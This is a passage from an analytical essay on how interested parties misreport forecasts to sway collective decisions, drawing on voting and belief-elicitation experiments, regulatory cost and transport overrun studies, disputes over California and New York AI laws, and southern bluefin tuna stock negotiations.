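None of the participants who had such an opportunity found it, but the test was lenient because they were students with a few minutes and no software. A company could find the profitable report by trying a few thousand combinations on a computer. When participants knew one another's ideals, 89% of the rule's results were efficient, compared with 65% under the average.

#### A vote outside the laboratory

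People seem to exaggerate less when they have no money at stake. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) studied a real decision at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They invited 510 students, in 30 groups of 17, to divide €100 per group between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half of the groups used the average of the votes and half used the median. The voters received no payment.

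Only five of the 74 students who voted in averaging groups said that their vote differed from what they really wanted, as did six of the 66 in median groups. Votes were no more spread out in the averaging groups, although strategic voters there should have moved to the extremes.

The students voted once, without seeing earlier results, and some probably cared little about either project. Self-reports may also miss people who don't like to admit voting strategically. The experiment is good evidence that averaging doesn't automatically make people exaggerate, but weak evidence about the gas-plant owner, who would profit from the verdict, as the laboratory participants did.

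### Discussion before a unanimous vote

Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theory predicts that a unanimity requirement makes it harder for committee members to be candid with one another. Goeree and Yariv (2011) studied such committees in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*. Participants held private information relevant to a group decision, which they made by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Group members had either common or conflicting interests. Some groups voted without talking, while others could first exchange messages in their own words.

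Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different results, in the direction theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced the differences and improved decisions under every rule. Participants sent their messages to the whole group and consistently revealed what they knew. They were much more candid than the theory suggests, even when their interests conflicted.

One explanation is that people dislike lying to one another. Another is that they don't work out when a lie would help. The wind-farm owner could safely lie about his bad test because he kept his veto, but few people would realize that in a short conversation. The difference matters for a safety check, because a dislike of lying might carry over to the engineers who write the models, but a company's advisers would have months to notice an opportunity that a participant missed.

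The findings also depend on discussion being free. When later experimenters made communication costly, the voting rules again produced different results, and communication stayed high only under unanimity. Studying a model carefully enough to discuss it takes a lot of work, so a unanimity rule might have an advantage here that the theory of candour leaves out.

*A rationale for unanimity in committees* gives another argument for unanimity, which applies when members gain or lose from how they personally vote. Suppose a hospital director would be blamed for signing off a dispatcher that later failed. If three signatures out of five are enough, she can refuse to sign and let the others approve a dispatcher she privately thinks is safe. Under unanimity, her refusal would block it, so she has more reason to vote on its merits. The paper shows in a model that unanimity can then support truthful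 communication. But a director who fears blame much more than she values the dispatcher would still refuse.

### Payments that participants misunderstand

A payment rule that rewards honesty in theory can still lead people to misreport. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule, which experimental economists regard as one of the best methods for eliciting beliefs. It works like the quadratic score but pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, so a participant's attitude to risk shouldn't affect the report. Someone who reports a probability h for an event wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − h)² if the event happens and 1 − h² if it doesn't.

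The 2020 version of the study, *Belief Elicitation*, found that more than 40% of reports were false when participants had clear information about the incentives. Only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended to be too close to the middle of the scale. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the quantitative details of the incentives, and became less truthful when the experimenters gradually released those details.

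The rule might mislead people. Suppose, for example, that a participant believes an event has a 20% chance of happening. Reporting 30% instead of 20% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the event happens and lowers it from 96% to 91% if it doesn't. The 15-point gain is larger than the five-point loss, but the event is four times as likely not to happen as to happen, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. A participant who gives the two cases roughly equal attention will report a figure that is too high.

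Danz and colleagues also removed the question about beliefs and had participants choose directly among the chances of winning that the rule offers. Most did not choose the option that should have been best for them, which suggests that the incentives themselves, rather than difficulty in judging probabilities, caused much of the error. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards the middle by reanalysing the original data, so it checks the analysis but adds no new evidence about how people behave.

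Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared several such payment schemes with simple unpaid questions online. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* on 190researchblog, the schemes' theoretical advantages did not always lead to better data.

A pull towards the middle would badly distort reports of rare harms. If five parties believe that the probability of harm is 0.0001 and all drift up to 0.01, the pooled figure is ten times the harm limit of 0.001, and no pooling rule can correct an error they all share. The binarized rule would barely discourage this drift, because even with a prize of £1 million, reporting 0.01 instead of 0.0001 costs a party only about £98 on average. The drift might be weaker at such low probabilities, and professional forecasters might resist it better than students do. But a regulator should test its payment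 scheme on the people who will use it before trusting their reports.

Withholding the formula is a simple remedy when participants care only about the prize, but it is much less suitable when a party has a stake in the verdict. A licensed company would probably demand to see the rule that determines its fines, and could reasonably challenge a regulator that refused. Without the formula, the company also couldn't tell whether the penalty for lying exceeded its gain from the verdict.

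### Traders paid to distort a price

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) paid some participants to make the group's estimate wrong. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true value. The experimenters then offered some traders extra money that depended on the median trading price.

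These traders bid higher, as expected, but prices remained as accurate as before because the other traders offset the effect. A trader who notices that a price is too high can profit by selling, and can sell more if the error is large. In a linear pool with fixed weights, the hospital can't gain extra weight by noticing that the gas-plant owner has exaggerated. It can only exaggerate in the opposite direction, which it has no reason to do if it also cares about its record. The result is therefore encouraging for markets but provides little evidence about the mixture rule.

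*Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* tested whether traders can mislead people who rely on market prices. Observers with no private information forecast an asset's value from the prices alone. In one treatment, some traders cared what the observers would forecast and tried to manipulate the prices, but there was no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate. Even without manipulation, the prices reflected only part of the traders' information.

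In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, however, Deck, Lin and Porter report an experiment in which manipulators succeeded. Traders with ample money and no aim other than to distort the price could destroy its value as information and mislead the people who relied on it. The gas-plant owner's position is closer to theirs. If blocking the policy is worth £1 million to him, he can afford to lose several hundred thousand pounds in a market, while the traders who know better may have much less money to bet against him.

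A distorted price can also last long enough to affect a decision. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) moved prices at random in 817 prediction markets and found that the effects had partly faded but were still visible after 60 days. This should worry a regulator that relies on a market's price on a single day, because a party could time its trades for that day.

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* tested markets whose prices determine which option an organisation carries out. In theory, the organisation must sometimes choose at random to keep traders honest. The experiment suggests that manipulation may be less of a problem in practice, and that when it is less of a problem, always choosing the option with the best price leads to better decisions than choosing partly at random. A regulator would welcome this, since it would not have to run policies that had failed the safety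 check. But the experiment was designed to isolate the effects of cancelling bets on options that nobody carries out, so it is weak evidence about traders who would earn a large sum from the decision itself.

### What changes in a real safety check

The participants in Cyprus exaggerated for very little money. Louis and colleagues paid €1 for every 80 points, but only in ten of the 80 rounds, so moving a result ten points closer to one's ideal was worth about 1.6 cents on average. A party with £1 million at stake has a far stronger motive to exaggerate, but lying would also have more serious consequences. Unlike a participant who enters 100 instead of 70 in a game, a company that reports a failure rate it doesn't believe is making a false statement to a regulator. Fear of prosecution or embarrassment might restrain it, particularly if its engineers have written down a different figure.

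The scales in the pooling experiments were also too coarse for rare events. Participants in Cyprus chose whole numbers from 1 to 100, so on a percentage scale they couldn't have distinguished a belief of 0.0001 from the 0.0046 that blocks a policy under the linear pool. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to tell a lie as effective and as hard to recognise as reporting 0.0046 instead of 0.0001.

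In the laboratory, participants also learned the result before they went home, and in most of the pooling experiments they could adjust their next report within minutes. A party forecasting a long outage might wait decades for evidence. This difference matters much more for the findings on scoring rules and markets, which use outcomes, than for those on averages and medians, which don't.

A more realistic experiment would give each participant a small model with several uncertain parts, private evidence about some of them, and a bonus for getting a particular verdict. An auditor would then inspect the models without knowing which verdict each participant was rewarded for. The experimenters could measure how often participants lied and whether they hid the lie in the part of the model the auditor was least able to check.

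## Forecasts by interested parties compared with outcomes

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't know what an honest report would have been, but they can compare forecasts with outcomes and check whether the errors favour the forecaster. A company facing a new rule gains by overstating the rule's cost, as the gas-plant owner does by overstating harm. A city that wants a railway gains by understating the railway's cost, as the wind-farm owner does by understating risk. Researchers have studied both kinds of forecast for decades.

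### What regulation was expected to cost

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost estimates for 28 rules, mostly environmental and workplace safety rules in the United States, with later studies of what the rules cost. The estimates of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. The 1999 working paper behind the article, which has the same title, counted an estimate as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within its stated margin of error.

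Harrington and colleagues used only regulators' estimates. They left out industry's because companies might overstate costs strategically, so their count is not direct evidence about parties who wanted to block a rule. For rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), estimates of the cost per unit of pollution were too high about as often as they were too low. Total costs were lower than estimated partly because the rules removed less pollution than expected, either because companies didn't comply or because there was less pollution to remove. In those cases the regulator had overestimated the benefits too.

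Other reviews do include industry's estimates. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) surveys several of these reviews, including those by Hart Hodges (1997), the White House budget office (OMB, 2005) and the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett (1980).

| Review | Rules compared | Industry's estimates | Regulators' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett | 5 | Too high for 4 | Too high for 3 |
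| Hodges | 12 | Too high for all 12, and more than double for 11 | Not the focus |
| Harrington and colleagues | 28 | Left out | Too high for 14, too low for 3 |
| OMB | 40 | Not counted | Too high for 16, too low for 12, about right for 12 |

The contrast between the columns is suggestive, but Hodges's figures are less straightforward than they look. The asbestos estimate he included in an article with Eban Goodstein in The American Prospect came from a consulting firm hired by OSHA, not from industry. Harrington and colleagues also objected that he sometimes compared a forecast with a later forecast instead of an actual cost.

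Comparing estimates of the same rule's cost by parties with different interests is more informative, because any later invention that made the rule cheaper would have surprised them all. Anderson and Sherwood (2002) made this comparison for rules on fuel and vehicle emissions in *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs*. Estimates from every source tended to exceed the price changes that followed, but EPA's did so by the least. Oosterhuis, Monier and colleagues (2006) report in *Ex-post estimates of costs to business of EU environmental legislation* that industry's estimates for the fuel rules were between nearly two and six times the actual price increases.

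Industry's forecasts aren't always the least accurate. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that carmakers' cost estimates were usually higher than regulators'. The regulator estimated that an extra rear brake light would cost up to $7.07, while industry estimated up to $17. But Harrington and colleagues mention that the rule cost about twice the official forecast, so industry may have been closer.

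Interested parties also make some of the comparisons between forecasts and outcomes. NADA, the American car dealers' association, published a study concluding that EPA had underestimated the cost of emission rules for trucks by a factor of two to five. NADA used the result to argue against new fuel economy rules for cars. Its interest doesn't make the study wrong, but a regulator that scores parties on their track records should not let those parties calculate the scores.

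### High estimates without dishonesty

Oosterhuis and colleagues studied six areas of European environmental law and found that forecast costs were often about twice the actual costs, but they saw little evidence that companies had knowingly supplied biased figures. Companies tended to settle on high estimates when the technology was uncertain, and some figures based on early, stricter drafts stayed in circulation after the drafts had changed. They also noted that firms selling pollution controls may gain by understating their cost.

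Acid rain is the example critics of industry cite most often. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide were as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits to emit a ton were selling for about $150 when Harrington and colleagues wrote. Some of the difference came from developments that were hard to foresee. Scrubbers removed about 95% of the sulphur instead of the expected 80 to 85%, and power stations could blend far more low-sulphur coal into their fuel than engineers had thought possible. Railway deregulation also cut emissions independently of the law.

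If companies warn that a rule would be ruinously expensive and win a delay, they have longer to find a cheaper way to comply. When the rule finally takes effect and costs little, the warning looks like a lie, although it might have been roughly right had the rule taken effect at once. During the two years in which EPA prepared its rule on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, companies worked hard to find substitutes.

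Regulators also have reasons to overestimate costs. According to Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, an agency may choose cautious figures to protect a rule from challenge in court. Companies will complain if the agency's estimate is much too low, but nobody has as strong a reason to complain if it is much too high. Stakeholder review can therefore bias estimates upward even if every correction is accurate, because the corrections all raise the estimate.

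Simpson objects on statistical grounds that neither of the usual measures, the share of estimates that were too high and the average ratio of estimate to outcome, can show bias. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing £60 million and a 20% chance of costing £260 million. An honest forecast of the average cost is £100 million, which will be too high four times out of five. The average ratio misleads even when the possible outcomes are symmetric. If a rule is equally likely to cost £50 million or £150 million, an unbiased forecast of £100 million is either twice the outcome or two-thirds of it, and those ratios average 1.33.

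Simpson instead regressed estimates on outcomes for 18 pairs and could not reject the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased. With so few pairs, from such different rules, he could easily have missed a moderate bias. He mainly concluded that the estimates were inaccurate, whether too high or too low. His argument is also a weaker defense of industry than of regulators, because skewed costs can explain why most honest forecasts turn out too high, but not why companies' forecasts of a rule exceed EPA's forecasts of the same rule.

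Later reviews of regulators' estimates have found little consistent bias. Fraas and colleagues examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and could not say whether costs were generally above or below the estimates. For ten of the 13 rules, companies complied differently than EPA had expected. They add that the data can't be used to test any hypothesis about the agency's motives. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reported 34 comparisons across 24 rules, with a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. There were also large underestimates. In 2013 the price of biofuel credits, which sets an upper bound on what the renewable fuel rule added to wholesale fuel prices, exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400%.

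An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, claims that agencies overstate the benefits of their rules to win support for them. An agency with that motive should also understate costs, but Harrington and colleagues found no sign that EPA or OSHA did so systematically.

### Transport projects that cost more than forecast

The best-known evidence on forecasts by promoters who want approval is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002). It compared the construction costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in total, with the estimates available at the time of the decision to build. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects.

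| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All | 28% | 39 |

The standard deviations, which are in percentage points, are large enough that the average is a poor guide to any single project. But if the errors had been random, overruns and savings would have been about equally common.

Benefits show a similar pattern in a much smaller sample. Harrington and colleagues cite Don Pickrell's 1992 study of rail projects in eight American cities, where officials had greatly overestimated ridership and underestimated the cost of building and running the lines. Pickrell blamed federal subsidies that favoured expensive projects.

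One objection to Flyvbjerg and colleagues' method is that an estimate made at the decision to build is bound to be rough, and that projects change afterwards. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences to a light rail line, so the city paid more but got a better line. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that decision makers rely on the early estimate, and that rough estimates should err in both directions. They also argue that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work they will have to add later, because omitting it makes approval more likely.

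#### Error or lying

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that lying explains the pattern best. If poor methods or inexperience were to blame, forecasts should have improved, but the researchers found no improvement over 70 years. They reject optimism for a similar reason, since a whole profession would have had to fool itself for decades. They also note that overruns were smallest for roads, and speculate that incentives explain the difference. In the United States, states receive most of their road money by formula, whereas rail projects more often have to compete for approval, so rail promoters have more to gain from a low estimate.

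The argument that forecasters would have learned to correct their optimism is weaker than it looks, because a railway can take ten years to build, and by then the people who forecast its cost may have moved on and never have to learn from the result. Employers may also promote optimists, in which case incentives would keep forecasts low even though each forecaster believed their own figures.

Selection can produce overruns without optimism or lies. Suppose ten proposed railways would each cost £100 million. Honest engineers estimate half of them at £80 million and half at £120 million, and the government builds only those estimated at less than £100 million. All five railways it builds will overrun by 25%, although the ten estimates were right on average. Harrington and colleagues describe a version of this effect within a single project, where planners choose each component partly because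 its estimate is low. An experienced forecaster could correct for the effect, so an overrun that persists for 70 years still needs an explanation, which might be that nobody had a reason to correct for it.

The most direct evidence of lying comes from interviews. Martin Wachs spoke to officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects, and many told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the forecast costs and raised the forecast passenger numbers of a project for a local politician who wanted it built. Wachs acknowledged that his sample was small and most of his evidence circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also say they have not conclusively proved that lying is the main cause, and they call for interviews covering many more projects.

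The dispute continues. In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in a critique that the evidence did not support the charge of deception. Flyvbjerg and twelve co-authors replied in a 2019 article (listed in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, 2021). In the article's title, they present the disagreement as one about statistical error in research.

An honest error can also turn into misreporting during a project. Harrington and colleagues recount how French engineers in the 1880s, misled by their experience at Suez, honestly underestimated the cost of a canal through Panama. Once the company's leaders understood the true scale of the work, they refused to revise the figures because they feared the share price would collapse. Since the figures stayed the same, an outsider comparing the forecast with the outcome could not have told when the misreporting began.

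### What errors in one direction can establish

The two bodies of evidence together make a better case for strategic misreporting than either does alone. Innovation can explain why rules cost less than companies predicted, but Harrington and colleagues ask why the same progress so rarely makes railways and bridges cheaper than forecast. Optimism can explain why promoters underestimate costs, but not why companies overestimate the cost of rules. Selection should make those overestimates less common, because a rule is more likely to pass if its cost is underestimated. Strategic misreporting predicts both the underestimates and the overestimates without any further assumption.

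Strategic misreporting is only one possible explanation. Companies and promoters might believe what suits them, in which case their errors would follow their interests without anyone lying. This may not matter much to a regulator that only wants to correct the figures, because a correction based on past errors works equally well for wishful thinking and for lies, provided the party doesn't respond by exaggerating more. The distinction matters more for penalties, since a fine for false statements won't deter somebody who thinks the statement is true.

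A stakeholder's interests can also be harder to identify than they seem. Harrington and colleagues mention that du Pont held patents on promising substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, so a ban might have increased its market share. A company in that position has a reason to understate the cost of a rule, but a researcher who assumed that every company opposes regulation would take its low estimate as honest.

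The documented exaggerations are small compared with the 46-fold lie that the gas-plant owner needed under the linear pool, but they are large enough to change close verdicts. Suppose again that five parties have equal weights, share the same honest belief and face a harm limit of 0.001. If one party doubles its figure, the linear pool rises by 20%, which blocks any policy whose believed risk is above about 0.00083. If it multiplies its figure by six, the pool doubles and the threshold drops to 0.0005. Under every-model consensus, the same sixfold exaggeration lowers the threshold to about 0.00017.

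These comparisons probably understate how much a party might misreport in a safety check. The cost of a rule or a railway becomes at least partly visible within a few years, and a company that was wrong by a factor of 50 would look foolish. A party that exaggerates the chance of a rare accident runs much less risk of looking foolish. The studies also cover only rules and railways that went ahead, so they omit any proposal that an exaggerated estimate stopped.

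### Predictions about AI laws

The same difficulty affects the dispute over California's SB 1047. The bill would have required safety protocols from developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, predicted that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, so companies could not avoid it by leaving the state. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had recently co-founded an AI company, expected it to hurt open-source developers and academic research. Nobody can check these forecasts against outcomes because the bill was vetoed.

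One forecast used to argue against the bill can still be tested. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, argued that training would become more expensive and that more and more start-ups would therefore cross the $100 million threshold. Training costs don't depend on whether the bill passed, so a researcher could count the start-ups that have since spent that much training a model. The main obstacle is that companies rarely publish what they spend on training.

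Supporters of SB 1047 also made predictions. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Evaluators can test whether a model gives that kind of help, but the warning would be hard to refute because it included no date or probability. Even if an attack occurred, it would not show that SB 1047 would have prevented it.

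Each side accused the other of exaggerating. Wiener objected to claims by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, another investor in start-ups, that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. He said the penalty was for knowingly making false statements to the state. Legislators later removed the perjury provision. Anyone could settle this dispute by reading the bill, but Andreessen Horowitz's broader claim that the bill would burden start-ups was a forecast.

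The accusations continued over SB 53, a narrower law that Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that it could drive out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic, an AI developer that had endorsed the law, of using fear to capture regulators and of damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers, and he pointed to the law's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

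Sacks's charge resembles the suspicion about du Pont, that a company may support a rule because the rule hurts its rivals more than itself. Anthropic's possible motive and Andreessen Horowitz's investments are reasons to examine each firm's forecasts closely, but neither is evidence that a forecast was dishonest.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so researchers can start to check what both sides predicted. They could count the start-ups that train large models in California and compare the trend with other states. If exempt companies, those below the revenue threshold, do no worse than similar companies elsewhere, it will be harder to argue that the law is squeezing them out. The effect of one transparency law may still be too small to detect in an industry that is changing so fast. California's emergency services office will also publish yearly summaries of the incidents that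 developers report. These should show how common serious incidents are, although developers have a stake in the answer and may not report every incident.

Critics of New York's RAISE Act warned that developers might stop offering their most advanced models in the state. Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the state assembly, said developers would have no economic reason to. The critics' forecast is easier to check because, once the act takes effect, anyone in New York will be able to see which models are on sale. However, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. If the models stay on sale, the critics can fairly reply that their warning was about a stricter bill.

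## Cases in which parties negotiated with rival models

Fisheries negotiators sometimes have to run their forecasts through a common procedure, which people arguing over a proposed law rarely have to do. In the 1990s, Japan, Australia and New Zealand used rival models of southern bluefin tuna, an expensive migratory fish, to argue over how much they could safely catch. Their dispute closely resembles a safety check with several world models. The catch limit was the policy, the models predicted whether the stock would recover, and the countries supplying the models all had fleets with money at stake.

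### Hundreds of models and three sets of weights

Japan, Australia and New Zealand cut their combined catch limit from 38,650 tonnes in 1985 to 11,750 tonnes in 1989. Japan gave up the most, 74% of its earlier share, and the Japan Fisheries Association, an industry body, stressed this during the later dispute. Australia and New Zealand's *Matters for further elaboration by the Parties* (1999) gives the annual shares in the mid-1990s as 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. From 1995 Japan repeatedly asked for more, and the other two refused.

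In 1994 Australia, Japan and New Zealand set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), which aimed to rebuild the breeding stock to its 1980 level by 2020. Its scientists ran hundreds of versions of one basic model, which works backwards from the ages of the fish caught to estimate how many were in the sea. Each delegation then weighted every version by how well it believed the version represented reality, and averaged the results.

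*An overview of recent southern bluefin tuna stock assessments* (Polacheck, Preece and Klaer, 1998) reports that the estimated chance of recovery at current catches ranged from 6% to 87%. Most of the difference came from the weights. Two delegations found recovery unlikely and one found it fairly likely. The overview doesn't name the delegations, but the more optimistic one was presumably Japan, which wanted the larger quota.

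Each delegation in effect applied a mixture rule with its own weights. No rule combined the three results, and the commission could set a new limit only if all three countries agreed, as under per-party sign-off. After 1997 they failed to agree and kept to their old shares. The veto therefore let fishing continue at the old rate, whether or not the stock could sustain it, whereas a veto in a safety check usually keeps a new system switched off.

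### What the delegations disagreed about

The commission invited three outside scientists to observe the 1998 meetings. Their report, CCSBT's *Southern bluefin tuna 1998 Peer Review Panel* (1998), found that the results depended mainly on two assumptions.

One question was how many fish to assume were in squares of ocean that nobody had fished. Scientists judged the size of the stock largely from how many fish Japanese boats caught for a given effort in each square, but the boats didn't visit every square every year. One approach assumed that an unvisited square held as many fish as the visited ones, and another assumed that it held none. The second assumption makes the stock look much worse if the fleet works fewer squares than it used to. The panel called that assumption unrealistic. It thought the first could be right in some years, but expected neither to be right all the time. More modelling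 wouldn't settle the question, because the existing data contained almost nothing about unfished squares.

The other assumption was how to treat tuna aged 12 or over, which the models lumped together and which made up more than a quarter of the catch by weight. The scientists had 14 options for handling this group. According to Polacheck and colleagues, this choice affected the estimated chance of recovery even more than the empty squares did. The panel's solution was to track ages separately up to at least 20, which would make the 14 options unnecessary.

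The panel also recommended that the commission stop averaging over hundreds of versions and look at small decision tables instead. In the invented example below, the optimist gives 80% weight to the assumption that unvisited squares hold fish, and the pessimist gives it 20%.

| Catch limit | Chance of recovery if unvisited squares hold fish | Chance if they hold none | Optimist's average | Pessimist's average |
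|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 75% | 15% | 63% | 27% |
| Reduced | 95% | 60% | 88% | 67% |

If the countries want at least an even chance of recovery, the averages leave them deadlocked over the current limit. The two middle columns show that the reduced limit meets that target under either assumption, so they could adopt it without agreeing on the weights. Nobody in this example submitted a false model. A delegation can get the result it wants by choosing its weights, and an auditor who checked every equation would find no errors.

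### Whether the weights were honest

Several things suggest that the delegations chose their weights strategically. The panel wrote that the process "cannot be described as scientifically neutral", and that participants sometimes behaved like advocates of a national point of view. The parties had very little trust in one another's assessments. The weights did not explicitly account for how well each version fitted the data, so a delegation could favour a poorly fitting version without explaining why. The delegations' weightings gave similar estimates of the current stock but very different projections of the stock 22 years later, which nobody could check for a long time.

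None of this proves that anyone misreported their beliefs. Honest forecasts also diverge more over longer horizons, and a country may simply send scientists whose sincere views suit it. The panel did not question anyone's expertise, and it declined to judge one delegation's weights against another's. A review published by Australia's FRDC, which funds fisheries research, considered Australian tuna research credible but found it hard to separate the research's effect on domestic management from its use in supporting Australia's position in the commission. If the researchers couldn't easily be separated from the negotiation, an outsider had little chance of telling whether their stated views were sincere or strategic.

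Polacheck and colleagues report that the committee's projections from 1982 to 1993 had consistently been too optimistic, and that adding another year of data lowered the estimated chance of recovery under every delegation's weights. Both findings count against the high forecast, but Polacheck and both colleagues worked for Australia's national research agency. The panel had no time to do its own check and relied on an earlier study led by Klaer.

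The outside panel also found that fishing pressure on older tuna had probably fallen over 15 years but that pressure on young tuna had not, and it suggested catching fewer young fish. This was awkward for Australia, whose fishery took young tuna while Japan's longline boats took older ones (Tsuji, 1998, *Stock status of southern bluefin tuna*). The panel based its advice on features common to most of the analyses, which no single delegation could have produced by adjusting its weights.

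Nobody can now score the 1998 forecasts properly. They assumed that catches would stay at the current level until 2020, and catches did not.

### An experiment that one side wanted for the fish

The dispute was about squares where nobody fished, so an obvious remedy was to fish there. Japan proposed this, but it would also keep the extra catch. A regulator faces a similar problem if the company that wants a policy approved offers to run it as a trial.

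According to Polacheck (2002), the commission adopted principles for experimental fishing in 1996, but efforts to design a programme failed, partly because there was no framework for making decisions. Japan went ahead alone in 1998 and 1999. The panel had accepted in 1998 that such fishing might help, but only with a design that would produce useful information without harming the stock. It also wanted the parties to discuss alternatives such as sonar surveys, which don't require catching more fish.

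Australia and New Zealand took the matter to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which ordered Japan to stop its experimental fishing in August 1999. In its *Statement in Response*, Japan complained that its opponents had ignored the independent scientists the commission had invited. A year later a second tribunal found that it had no jurisdiction, so the order lapsed. The New Zealand news site Scoop reported that this tribunal did not consider the merits of the case. The countries then agreed that a panel of outside scientists would design a joint research programme, and Japan promised not to fish experimentally on its own again.

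Serdy (2016) sees striking similarities between this episode and Japan's scientific whaling, over which Australia later took Japan to the International Court of Justice. In both cases the party that designed the experiment profited directly from it, so opponents found it hard to accept the results even if the science was sound.

### Settling the catch rule before the data arrive

In 2002 the commission began to develop a management procedure, a formula that turns new monitoring data into a catch limit. A simple one might raise the limit by 5% whenever the catch rate rises by 10%. Scientists test candidate formulas by simulating decades of fishing under many models of the stock. The parties then adopt one that performs well across the models and use it to calculate the recommended limit.

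This changes what a party can gain by misreporting. The parties argue about the models once, before they see the next few years of data, so a country that dislikes a particular year's limit can't easily get it changed by reweighting the models. Mistakes in the models also matter less, because if the stock is weaker than the simulations assumed, catch rates should fall and the formula will cut the limit.

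The parties still have to choose which models to test against and how much weight to give each. Basson, Polacheck and Davies (2007), in *The management procedure*, explain that the CCSBT's scientists set the weights partly by how well each scenario fitted the data and partly by agreement in advance, and describe some of this as ad hoc. The method was still a mixture rule, but the delegations shared one set of weights instead of each having its own. An independent panel and an outside software developer took part in the work, much as the 1998 reviewers had recommended.

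The scientific committee agreed on a formula in 2005, and the commission adopted it in principle. Then two reviews, one of Japanese fish markets and one of Australian tuna farms, showed that for at least 15 years longline boats had caught large amounts of tuna without reporting it. The reviews also suggested that the recorded ages of fish in Australia's catch might be wrong. Every formula on the shortlist relied on unverified catch rates from the logbooks of Japanese boats. The commission did not put the formula into effect.

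The committee had anticipated part of this. Its members knew they should test the formulas against errors in past catches, but they couldn't agree how, so the tests assumed the reported catches were exactly right. This had the same effect as the agreed-facts version of consensus, although the members may simply have lacked a good method.

The unreported catches were more likely meant to hide fishing above the quota than to sway the models. If crews had left fish out of their logbooks but recorded all their effort, the catch rate would have looked too low and the stock too weak, which would have hurt a fleet's case for a bigger quota. The false figures still undermined every delegation's models, including those of the honest delegations. Kolody and colleagues conclude in *Salvaged pearls* (2008) that parties should agree on how to monitor, share and verify data before they start developing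 a formula. They also suggest that the failed attempt to develop one may have helped the commission discover the under-reporting and agree on its first substantial change in the catch limit since 1989.

The scientists then rebuilt the shared model. *Exploration of the SBT operating model* (2009) describes a reference set of main scenarios and a separate group of robustness trials, which test less central assumptions. This division can help when one party insists on an extreme scenario, because the committee can examine it without letting it dominate the main result.

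In 2011 the commission adopted a new formula. According to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Southern bluefin tuna (STN)* (2024), the formula sets catch limits for three years at a time and is designed to give a 70% chance of rebuilding the breeding stock to 20% of its unfished level by 2035. In 2016 the formula gave a recommended limit of 17,647 tonnes a year for 2018 to 2020, about 50% more than the limit that caused the deadlock. Fisheries New Zealand reports that the members confirmed that figure. An Australian government document, *Application for reassessment*, now lists the stock as not overfished.

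The tuna case is the best evidence among these cases that fixing a rule in advance can restrain parties with rival models, because the same countries that had deadlocked accepted the formula's recommendations. The evidence isn't conclusive, since exposing the unreported catches may have helped the tuna as much as the formula did. A formula is also easier to accept while it is raising everyone's quota than when it requires a cut.

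### A whaling procedure that was never used for commercial hunting

The International Whaling Commission has a similar procedure for baleen whales, in case it ever allows commercial whaling again. Before applying it to a region, scientists run simulation trials, each based on a different account of the whales there.

In trials for Bryde's whales, the IWC considered one hypothesis in which two stocks live in neighbouring areas and another in which they mix in part of one area. If they mix, whalers in the mixing zone could take too many whales from one stock while apparently hunting the other. Guidelines written in advance determine which variants of the catch formula are acceptable, based partly on how their results compare with those from trials of a single stock.

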